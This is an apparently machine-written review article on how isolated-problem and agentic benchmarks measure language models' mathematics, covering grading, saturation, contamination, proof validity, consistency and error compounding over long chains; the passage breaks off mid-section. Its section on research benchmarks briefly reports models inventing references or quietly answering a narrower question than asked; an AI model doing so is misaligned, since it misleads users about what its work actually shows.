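# Testing the mathematical ability of language models with isolated problems and with agentic tasks

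## How do tests with isolated problems differ from agentic tests?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers measure its mathematical ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. In most early benchmarks, the model received a complete question and a grader checked its final number. Since about 2025, researchers have also built tests in which the model must take a series of actions to reach the answer, such as searching a database, running a program, and trying again when the program fails. The two kinds of test can rank the same models differently.

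An *isolated problem* is a self-contained mathematical question that the model receives whole, in its prompt, and that the grader scores by itself. An *agentic task* is one in which the model chooses a sequence of actions, sees what each action produced and decides what to do next. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, put the difference formally. At step $t$ the model has a history $h_t$ of everything it has seen and done. It writes some reasoning $z_t$ and then takes an action $a_t$, so that

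$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

The probability of a step is the probability of the reasoning times the probability of the action given that reasoning. On an isolated problem without tools, the only action is the answer, and the model gets no response to it. In an agentic task, every action adds to the history, so a poor early choice can make a later step fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

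### Terms

A *tool call* is a structured request from the model to another program, such as a search engine, a Python interpreter or a proof checker. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) gives a typical format. The model writes a short record with the name of a tool, "leansearch", and one argument, a plain-English description of the theorem it needs. The tool returns a list of matching theorems for use in *Lean*, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step of a proof.

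The *harness* is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt and tools, keeps the memory, and enforces the budget and stopping rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records the runs and grades them. It also notes that a score for "an agent" is always a score for the model and its harness together.

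A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the model's visible steps, tool calls and tool results on one task. In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained models that mix written reasoning with short programs. They wrote a trajectory as $r_1 a_1 o_1 \ldots r_{n-1} a_{n-1} o_{n-1} r_n$, where each $r$ is a piece of reasoning, each $a$ is a program and each $o$ is the output of that program. The last $r$ contains the answer.

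Ordinary software can check many answers by comparing two numbers or expressions. Where that fails, researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output against a rubric or a reference. The judge may score one output at a time or pick the better of two. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) warns that these verdicts are sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions, which is a reason to use judges sparingly. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) checks mathematical answers by symbolic matching and uses a judge only for problems whose reference answer is a free-form description that symbolic matching can't verify.

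Finally, *pass@k* is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran a larger number n, counted the c successes, and for each problem computed

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With 10 attempts, 3 successes and k = 2, it is 21/45, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Results depend heavily on k. A model that succeeds on three quarters of its attempts will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 98% of the time, but on all three only about 42% of the time. Anthropic calls the stricter measure, success on all k attempts, pass^k and recommends it where users need consistency.

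### One sum in three forms

In a test with isolated problems, the entire prompt might be "Flour costs 3 dollars a bag. Laura buys 4 bags and a pan that costs 5 dollars. How much does she spend?" The grader checks whether the model's answer is 17.

A model can misread the question, add one bag to the pan instead of four, and answer 8. It can also multiply wrongly, or find the correct answer, 17, and lose the point because it wrote a sentence where the grader expected a bare number. A model that writes 4 × 3 = 13 and then 13 + 5 = 17 makes two mistakes but earns full marks. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) notes that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, but it still labels solutions as correct or incorrect by the final answer alone.

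Scoring the same solution step by step means marking two lines, 4 × 3 = 12 for the flour and 12 + 5 = 17 for the total. This catches the pair of mistakes that cancelled out, but it also makes grading difficult in new ways. If the model writes 4 × 3 = 13 and 13 + 5 = 18, the *first error*, meaning the earliest incorrect step, is the multiplication. The addition is correct given the 13, and someone has to decide whether it earns credit. If the model correctly writes 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 17 on one line, a grader that looks for the two steps of a reference solution may mark one as missing. An LLM judge may also misjudge a line.

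The agentic version of the problem leaves the prices out of the prompt. The model learns that Laura bought 4 bags of flour and a pan, and it has a tool that searches a collection of receipts. In a successful run, it searches for the flour and finds a price of 3 dollars a bag, then searches for the pan, finds a price of 5 dollars, and answers 17. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind built from school word problems, and its database contains a document named "laura_flour_purchase_receipt".

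The model can still get the arithmetic wrong. It may also skip the search and guess the prices. It may find the price of the flour but leave out the pan and answer 12. It may open a receipt from another month, when flour cost 4 dollars, and correctly calculate 21 from the wrong price. It may write a tool call that the harness cannot read. Other failures come from outside the model. The search engine can rank the right receipt too low, or the harness can end the run one search too early. A grader that checks only the final number marks all of these answers wrong without distinguishing between the causes.

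| | Isolated problem | Solution scored by steps | Agentic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Quantities and prices | Quantities and prices | Quantities only |
| What it may do | Write | Write | Write, search, read the results |
| What the grader scores | 17 | 12, then 17 | 17, and perhaps the searches |
| What budget it has | One written solution | One written solution | For example, ten searches and one answer |

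### The four choices behind a test

Each row of the table is a choice that a test designer has to make, and changing one need not change the others. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) separates these choices unusually well. The researchers ran 15 systems on the same 133 research-level problems twice, once with plain reasoning and once with tools. In each comparison the model stayed the same, and only the access to tools and the accompanying instructions changed. Both conditions required answers in a form that SymPy, a Python library for algebra, could read, so a model could lose the point for a right answer in the wrong notation with or without tools.

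It is easy to confuse what the model receives with what it may do. ToRA worked on isolated problems, with every premise in the prompt, but it solved them in an agentic way, by running programs and reacting to their output. The same tasks can also become more agentic when the model is allowed to do more. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. In the original version, the prompt contained the relevant code and the model wrote its repair directly, which made the model more of a "semi-agent". Other groups later added a terminal so that the model could search and edit files itself.

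Scoring needs care even when the answer is a single number. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer, makes units optional and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order. Without such rules, a model could lose points for the way it wrote a correct answer.

Tests vary widely in how often they let a model use its tools. Gou and colleagues allowed three program runs per problem, the SageMath experiment allowed 15 tool calls, and Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 50 rounds of search in GSM-Agent. If Laura's two prices are in separate documents that no single search returns together, a model limited to one search can solve the task only by guessing, so its failures would not be evidence about its mathematical ability.

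People often treat "agentic" as a statement about scoring, and this is a mistake. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines agentic benchmarks as multi-step tasks that need planning, tool use and adaptive decisions, and adds that the score depends on completing the full task rather than on one intermediate prediction. That is a fair description of common practice, but it ties together two things that a designer can choose separately. All four combinations exist:

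- *Isolated problem, answer scored.* The MATH dataset works this way.
- *Isolated problem, steps scored.* *RealMath-Eval* (2026) concerns judges that score a single student's solution against a rubric and a reference answer, where a missing intermediate step or a case for partial credit can change the mark.
- *Agentic task, answer scored.* The search for Laura's receipts belongs here if only the 17 counts.
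- *Agentic task, steps scored.* *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluates agents that carry out AI research, and it scores how they work as well as what they achieve. It does so without an LLM judge and without assuming that there is one proper path to the solution.

### Two meanings of "atomic"

The word "atomic" is ambiguous in this field because it can describe a problem or an ability. A whole problem is atomic when it is posed alone, with nothing before or after it. An ability is atomic when a test exercises it apart from the other abilities a mathematician would use alongside it. Test items that isolate an ability in this way are *single-skill items*. "Work out 4 × 3 + 5" comes close to being one. Laura's shopping is a whole problem that takes some reading and setting up before the calculation.

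Research papers tend to use "atomic" to describe an ability. *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (Kuang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for abilities such as understanding a definition or constructing a counterexample. *Atomic MathReasoner* (2026) uses it the same way, and combines add-on modules, each for one skill, anew for each problem.

Each Olympiad problem stands alone but may require half a dozen abilities at once. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies Olympiad collections as "composite atoms", with several ability labels on each problem, and a collection for recognising handwritten formulas as "single atoms". A reader can tell from a low score on the Olympiad problems that a model lacks some ability, but not which one.

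The boundaries between abilities are also unsettled. The 2025 paper leaves out calculation on the grounds that it is hard to separate from reasoning and that a tool would do it better, but the 2026 benchmark, from an overlapping team, has 1,328 calculation items. The 2025 paper also counts algebra, geometry, analysis and topology as atomic abilities, but it tests them with whole problems sorted by subject, some of them from Olympiad collections. An item labeled "algebra" may therefore require a good deal besides algebra.

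### From word problems to agents

MATH appeared in March 2021, with 12,500 problems from high school competitions. The best language model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got 6.9% right. On a sample of 20 problems, a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, and a doctoral student who did not like mathematics got 40%. Extrapolating from the trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to match that student. GSM8K followed in October, with 8,500 word problems that take between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. This test was not completely isolated, because Cobbe and colleagues gave the model a calculator. They also found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it had to answer at once, although the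 working itself was not graded.

In 2023, a ToRA model with 34 billion parameters scored 50.8% on MATH by writing and running programs, while GPT-4 scored 42.5% by reasoning in words alone. Although ToRA could run programs, Gou and colleagues still tested it on self-contained questions and counted only final answers. Later systems such as *AgentMath* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach a model when to call a program and how to repair its own code.

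The tests caught up in 2025 and 2026. GSM-Agent hid the premises of its problems, and *ToolMATH* (2026) introduced a diagnostic benchmark for long sequences of tool use. *VALG* (2026) describes a parallel move from fixed competition and undergraduate problems towards research questions. ResearchMath-14K contains 14,056 such questions, and its makers recorded models that invented references or answered a narrower question than the one posed without saying so. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of agents that work on long tasks, finds that agentic benchmarks moved from single-step questions to jobs lasting hours, and that methods for validating them matured more slowly. Much of the literature it covers is now about whether the benchmarks measure what their makers say they measure.

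## What does a high score on isolated problems show?

Isolated problems are easy to grade. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it instantly and a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, keeps contests of this kind partly because their answers can be checked automatically (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). Other tests take far more time or money. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 expert judges took four weeks to grade about 5,000 written proofs. Some recent agents that write formal proofs cost over 50 dollars per problem, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*.

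Isolated problems also make it fairly easy to test every model under the same conditions. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a collection of 338 original problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, each model receives the same instructions, may run Python code and submits a short program that returns its answer. Each model also has a limit of one million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Technical trouble can still make conditions unequal. When GPT-5.2 Pro ran into timeouts, Epoch AI tested it by hand on the ChatGPT website instead, as *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains.

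Scores on different benchmarks also tend to agree. Epoch AI calculated a rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks in part of its collection, and the median was 0.73. A value of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median for pairs from the same field, such as mathematics or coding, differed by only 0.11 from the median for pairs from different fields. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks correlated positively across 39 models.

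A high score in mathematics is therefore some evidence of high scores elsewhere, but the strength of that evidence depends on which models are compared. One of the benchmarks in the Epoch AI data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Rankings may differ much more between benchmarks when the models were released within a few months of each other, and those are the models people usually choose between. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

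### Saturation and sampling error

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In May 2025, *MathArena* listed MATH and GSM8K as largely saturated. AIME has since become saturated too. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 contest, and LLM Stats' *AIME 2026* lists three Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and GLM-5.1, with scores between 95.3% and 96.4%. AIME has 30 problems, so the gap between the highest and lowest of these three scores is about a third of one problem.

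A difference that small means nothing, because 30 problems are a small sample. Suppose that a model would solve 90% of an unlimited supply of AIME problems. Its score on any particular 30 will vary, and the standard error gives the typical size of that variation:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{30}} \approx 0.055.$$

The error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the model could easily score 84% on one year's contest and 95% on the next without having changed. Halving the error would take four times as many problems.

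Running the same 30 problems again and again helps less than one might expect. Write $p_i$ for the model's chance of solving problem $i$. With $k$ runs on each of $n$ problems, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{nk},$$

and only the second part shrinks as $k$ grows. If a model always solves 27 of the problems and never solves the other three, every repeat gives exactly 90%, and the researchers learn nothing more about how it would do on different problems. Comparing two models on the same problems is usually more precise than this calculation suggests, since both tend to find the same problems hard.

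FrontierMath, which was supposed to last longer, has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4. After finding errors in 42% of the collection, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others in June 2026. Until then, a model could solve a faulty problem and still lose the point. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on the old Tier 4. On the corrected one, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Better models and a better answer key must both have contributed to the rise, but these scores alone don't show how much each did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98%, which leaves about one problem unsolved.

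Apex separated the leading models more clearly than any other problem set in the spring of 2026. The makers of MathArena assembled it from 2025 contest problems that none of the models they tried in August 2025 could solve. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on Apex 2025* gives the scores from May 2026.

| Problem set | Problems | Scores | Standard error at 90%, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 | GPT-5.5 97%, Kimi K2.6 96% | 5.5 points |
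| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, corrected | 295 | Claude Fable 5 87% | 1.7 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 43 | GPT-6 Astra 98%, Claude Fable 5 88%, GPT-5.5 about 75% | 4.6 points |
| Apex | 12 | GPT-5.5 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 61%, Claude Opus 4.7 41%, Kimi K2.6 24% | 8.7 points |

Kimi K2.6 scores one point below GPT-5.5 on AIME and 56 points below it on Apex, a large difference that the AIME scores did not reveal. But Apex has only 12 problems, and its makers chose them because earlier models had failed on them, so a score of 24% is weak evidence of how well a model solves hard contest problems in general. Apex also leaves little room for improvement, since STAR-PólyaMath, a system built on GPT-5.5, had already reached 94% in May. All of these scores are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.

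MathArena now puts more weight on questions from new research papers, with a new set every month. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on these questions in May. Changing the questions helps the benchmark continue to distinguish between models, but it also means that scores from different months come from different tests.

Saturation also makes it hard to learn why a model fails. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* that a model that scores 90% on AIME leaves only three wrong answers to study.

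### Contamination

Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, and this text can include benchmark problems along with their solutions. This is called *contamination*. If a school website had published the problem about Laura's flour and pan with its answer, a model could return 17 from memory without multiplying anything. Raising the price of flour from 3 dollars to 4 would expose this, because the correct answer would become 21 and a model relying on memory would still answer 17.

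*MathArena* tested models on new contests soon after they took place, instead of altering old problems. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, which many developers had been using to advertise their models. The method has to be repeated every year. Any model trained after February 2026, for example, may have seen the problems from that year's AIME.

A benchmark's developer can also keep the problems private, as Epoch AI does with most of FrontierMath. However, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. If OpenAI's models had learned from the problems OpenAI holds, they should do better on those than on the withheld ones, which can be checked by comparing their scores on the two sets.

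On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it did not (50%). The newer GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The problems withheld from OpenAI may have been easier.

On Tiers 1–3, the gap was in the opposite direction. OpenAI had all 290 of the problems then in use but the solutions to only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. By the formula above, a difference between groups of these sizes has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 10. Epoch AI found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was statistically significant. These comparisons are decent evidence against large-scale leakage of FrontierMath into those two models, but they would not have revealed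 a small effect. They also have no bearing on public contests, whose answers can be found with a web search.

A model can't have memorised the published answer to an open problem, because there isn't one. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a set of 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026.

### Right answers by wrong reasoning

A model asked what remainder the square of an odd number leaves when divided by 8 can try 1, 3 and 5, get a remainder of 1 each time, and answer 1. The answer is correct, but three cases do not prove it for every odd number. Extrapolating from examples can fail on other problems. The formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 39, but for $n = 40$ it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A grader that sees only final answers cannot tell whether a model knew why its answer was correct or extrapolated and was lucky. Guo and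 colleagues call generalizing from too few cases over-generalization, one of ten error types they looked for in models' proofs.

Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often models reach the right answer without a correct proof. They took 112 problems from MathArena that have a final answer, instructed several models to write full solutions, and kept only the solutions that ended in the right answer. Judges, most of them former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, then decided whether each solution was a correct proof. Requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's final-answer accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Two models with similar final-answer scores could therefore differ a lot in how often they justified their answers.

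The judges also made mistakes. Two of them independently graded about a tenth of the collection and agreed on 90.4% of that sample. If each judge errs with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$, which gives an error rate of about 5%. Judging errors could account for a good part of Gemini's loss of 8%, but not for o3's loss of 30%. The experiment measured how often the written argument was complete and correct, so a solution could fail for leaving out a justification even if every line in it was true.

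The best models became much better at writing proofs between 2025 and 2026. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must prove their answers, the best score in *MathArena* was below 25%. GPT-5.5 got 98% on the 2026 contest. Other models are further behind. Kimi K2.6 got 96% on AIME but 51% on the 2026 Olympiad, according to Doroshenko, who compiles model rankings in a newsletter. Part of that gap is due to the Olympiad's harder problems rather than the need for proofs.

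The gap also appears outside school contests. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had experts grade university-level proofs by an earlier group of models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Many of the proofs in analysis had a sound structure and looked plausible but contained a subtle but fatal gap. More recently, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found a reasoning error in 24 of 154 correct answers (about 16%) that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to hard physics questions.

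Models also frequently claim to have proved false statements, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. MathArena has a set of false research claims that a careful mathematician would reject, and Kimi K2.6 scored 16% on a March 2026 version. Ordinary final-answer problems don't test for this, because they always have an answer to find.

For the best models, the gap between giving correct answers and giving correct arguments has narrowed a lot, at least on contest problems. It is harder to say exactly how much, because the 2026 results come from different problems with different standards, and none repeats the matched comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues.

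### Getting it right every time

A model with 90% accuracy might solve the same nine problems out of ten every time, or it might solve every problem nine times out of ten. In the first case, a user can learn which problems to avoid giving the model, but in the second, the user has to check every answer.

Much of what looked like missing ability in early-2025 and GPT-5-era models was inconsistency. Epoch AI attributes these models' remaining errors on medium-difficulty contest problems to unreliability. It also found that GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 on the old version of FrontierMath in a single attempt, and 46% in at least one of 32 attempts. The larger figure is an estimate of what the model can do at its best, and someone still has to recognise which of the 32 attempts was right.

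*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's "reliability floor" with 544 prompts that most people would find easy, arranged in families of four closely related variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single attempt. By a lenient measure, which allowed several attempts and required only one correct answer per family, they solved every family. Their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%, under a strict measure that required success on repeated attempts and across the variants. Among all 18 models tested, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

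Small error rates can explain a fall of this size because they compound, as with pass^k. At 97% accuracy per answer, a model gets four independent answers all correct only 89% of the time.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these numbers to mathematics. First, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed on it at least once in four attempts, so the collection is weighted towards known weaknesses. Second, few of the prompts are mathematical in the usual sense. Only 12 of the 544 are plain arithmetic, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. Letting the models reason for longer helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures.

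*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) describes a test in which two versions of GPT-6 attempted the same 25 solvable problems in engineering calculation three times. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. After the first run, the uncertainty ranges of the two models' scores overlapped, so it was unclear whether the models differed. The repeated runs made the difference clear.

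### From solving problems to doing tasks

A high score on fresh problems with a correct answer key is fairly strong evidence that the model can usually find the right answer to problems of that kind under the conditions of the test. If the model scores highly compared with models released at many different times, it will probably also do well on other benchmarks. The score is weaker evidence that the model will do well when it has to search, run programs and recover from its own mistakes.

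Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* has some evidence from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum gave positive weight to every major benchmark, including those for mathematics, coding and agentic tasks, and accounted for about half of the variation. It behaves like a measure of general capability.

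The second component was weaker. It gave positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer (0.35), and negative weight to FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26) and tests of vision. Among models of similar general capability, those that did better on agentic tasks tended to do somewhat worse on very hard mathematics. Several Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were at the agentic end, and GPT-5 was near the other end. This result is only suggestive, because the component was only borderline significant and many missing scores were filled in using scores from similar models.

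Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. There may be a single underlying ability, so that a model that improves at mathematics improves at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and the scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both would produce the same correlations. A score of 98% on FrontierMath would be direct evidence about agentic work if there is a single ability, but if the abilities are separate, it would mainly be evidence that the developer had worked on mathematics. Judging the model's agentic ability would then require knowing what else the developer had worked on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra leads in computer use and software engineering as well as mathematics, which fits either explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers need to keep the mathematics the same and change what the model has to do with it.

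## Does skill on single steps carry over to long chains?

One way to test this is to link several problems into a chain, so that the answer to one supplies a number for the next. A model that nearly always solves each problem in isolation may still fail the chain, partly because a longer chain has more chances for error. Researchers therefore compare how often a model completes a chain with how often it would do so if each step were as hard as it is in isolation.

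### A chance of error at every step

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the result. A chain of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and 50 steps,

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

so a model that makes one mistake in a hundred steps fails about two chains in five. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set $p^n = 1/2$ and take logarithms:

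$$n = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln p} = \frac{-0.6931}{-0.01005} \approx 69.$$

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. When errors are rare, the halfway length is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step would not show up on a contest of 30 problems, but it raises the halfway length from 69 steps to 138.

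Models can also find and fix their own mistakes. If a model repairs 80% of its errors before they do any harm, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.998, and

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln 0.998} \approx 346.$$

A chain of fifty steps now succeeds about 90% of the time. This assumes that the model never makes a correct step wrong while checking it. If it did so once in a thousand correct steps, the rate of lasting errors would be about 0.003, and the chain length at which the model succeeds half the time would drop to about 231 steps.

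### Why real steps are not independent

Some chains are easier than others, and this alone can make the simple model's predictions too low. Suppose a language model never makes a mistake on half of its chains and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but its success rate after 50 steps is $(1 + 0.98^{50})/2 \approx 0.68$, which is higher than the $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$ predicted from the average. Later steps can also expose earlier mistakes. If Laura pays for her flour and pan with a 20-dollar note and her change comes out negative, that result can prompt the language model to recheck the total.

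The simple model can also overestimate success on long chains. As a chain goes on, the language model has more text to read, the numbers it needs may be further back, and the text may contain mistakes it made earlier. The later steps may also be harder than the early ones.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to measure the net effect. Testers first measure how often a model completes each step from a correct starting point, and multiply these rates to get an expected success rate. They then observe how often the model completes the whole chain without such help. The *horizon residual* is

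$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

In one example, an agent makes each of four software repairs with probability 80%, so it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual near zero means compounding is enough to explain the failures. A positive residual means the agent did worse than compounding predicts, but it doesn't show why.

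### Problems in a chain

*R-HORIZON* (2025) presents a method for chaining existing mathematics problems. The researchers kept problems with a whole-number answer and at least one whole number in the question. They used a language model to identify the numbers needed to solve each problem. In every problem after the first, they replaced one of these numbers with a formula that uses the previous problem's answer.

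One chain starts with a problem about a game in which two players take tokens from a stack, and the answer is 809. The next problem is about a woman's 9-kilometre walk, which takes her 4 hours at a certain speed. The chained version replaces the 4 with "the previous answer minus 805". A model that answered 809 therefore gets the original problem, while one that answered 808 has to work with 3 hours and will almost certainly get the second problem wrong too.

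Linking one problem to the next adds only one addition or subtraction, so the mathematics hardly changes. A chain counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. The researchers tested 25 models on chains of up to 16 problems from MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and on chains of up to five AIME problems. Accuracy fell as the chains got longer for all types of model. R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, solved 93.6% of single MATH500 problems but none of the 16-problem chains.

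The predictions below are the single-problem accuracy raised to the power of the chain's length.

| Model and problems | Single problems | Chain length | Predicted | Actual | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% | 1.61 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% | Undefined |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% | 0.83 |
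| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% | 0.04 |

The researchers' own prediction is more exact because it multiplies the pass rates of the particular problems in each chain. For the two models they analysed in detail, accuracy also fell further below this prediction as the chains got longer.

Compounding alone would therefore have lowered these models' scores considerably, but most scored far below even that prediction. The exception is Qwen3-235B-Thinking on AIME 2024, where the prediction was nearly right. This may be partly luck, because each AIME test had 30 chains built from only 28 usable problems, so one hard problem could recur in several chains.

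Memorization may also have helped the models, since AIME 2024 is the contest with strong signs of contamination. The researchers found that some models solved the last problem in a chain after getting an earlier one wrong, which should have been impossible because the last problem depends on the earlier answer. They suspect that the models had seen the problems in training.

### A choice and a sum

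Models can lose accuracy on chains of only two steps. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that need one everyday judgement followed by one arithmetic operation. In one, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the model has to work out how many items go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical ones must be stored there. It must recognise that the drill, cords and leaf blower are electrical, then add 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

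The researchers also wrote each half as a separate question. The judgement question asks which items are electrical. The arithmetic question names the three kinds of item and asks how many of those items there are in total.

They tested 61 models on 180 of these sets. Median accuracy was above 85% on each half, and the models typically got both halves right in nearly 75% of the sets. Median accuracy on the combined questions was 42%. People with no special training got both halves right 79% of the time and the combined question right 83% of the time, so combining the steps did not make the questions harder for them.

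The gap depends on which kinds of step the question combines. On average, a subset of 16 models got both halves right 80% of the time and the combined question right 51% of the time. The same models lost less than one percentage point on MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic. On Bamboogle, where both steps require recalling a fact, they got both halves right 53% of the time and the whole question right 52%. All three benchmarks use two-step questions, so the number of steps can't explain the difference.

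Alazraki and colleagues suggest that questions of this mixed kind are rare in training data, so models treat them as arithmetic and neglect the judgement. The combined questions were less predictable to the models, on a statistical measure, than the separate halves were, which supports the claim that such questions are rare in training data.

For the second half, the researchers looked in two small models for the neurons that contribute most to the right answer. The neurons for the combined questions overlapped by 39% and 54% with those for the arithmetic questions, but by only 3% and 10% with those for the judgement questions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an arithmetic question has nearly the same wording as the combined question and exactly the same answer (5, in the garage). One would therefore expect a large overlap however the model handled the judgement.

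The researchers' example of a failure fits their explanation better. When asked which of a user's sports events had at least 20 active athletes, Llama 3.3 70B correctly left out basketball. When it also had to count the events, it included basketball, reasoning that a session has several matches, so its total was wrong even though its addition was correct. Prompting models to break the question into smaller questions first only narrowed the average gap from 29 points to 27.

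It is unclear how far this result applies to stronger models. A preliminary test on 60 questions used two models that are now old. GPT-4o scored 72% on the judgements, 76% on the arithmetic and 68% on the combination. It got both halves right on at most 72% of the questions, so its gap was at most 4 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 92%, 94% and 71%. It got both halves right on at least 86% of the questions, so its gap was at least 15 points.

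### Mistakes in the history

If a model's error rate per step stayed constant, compounding alone would explain its failures on long chains. Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does, using a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns common words numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it is given one word and must add that word's value to a running total.

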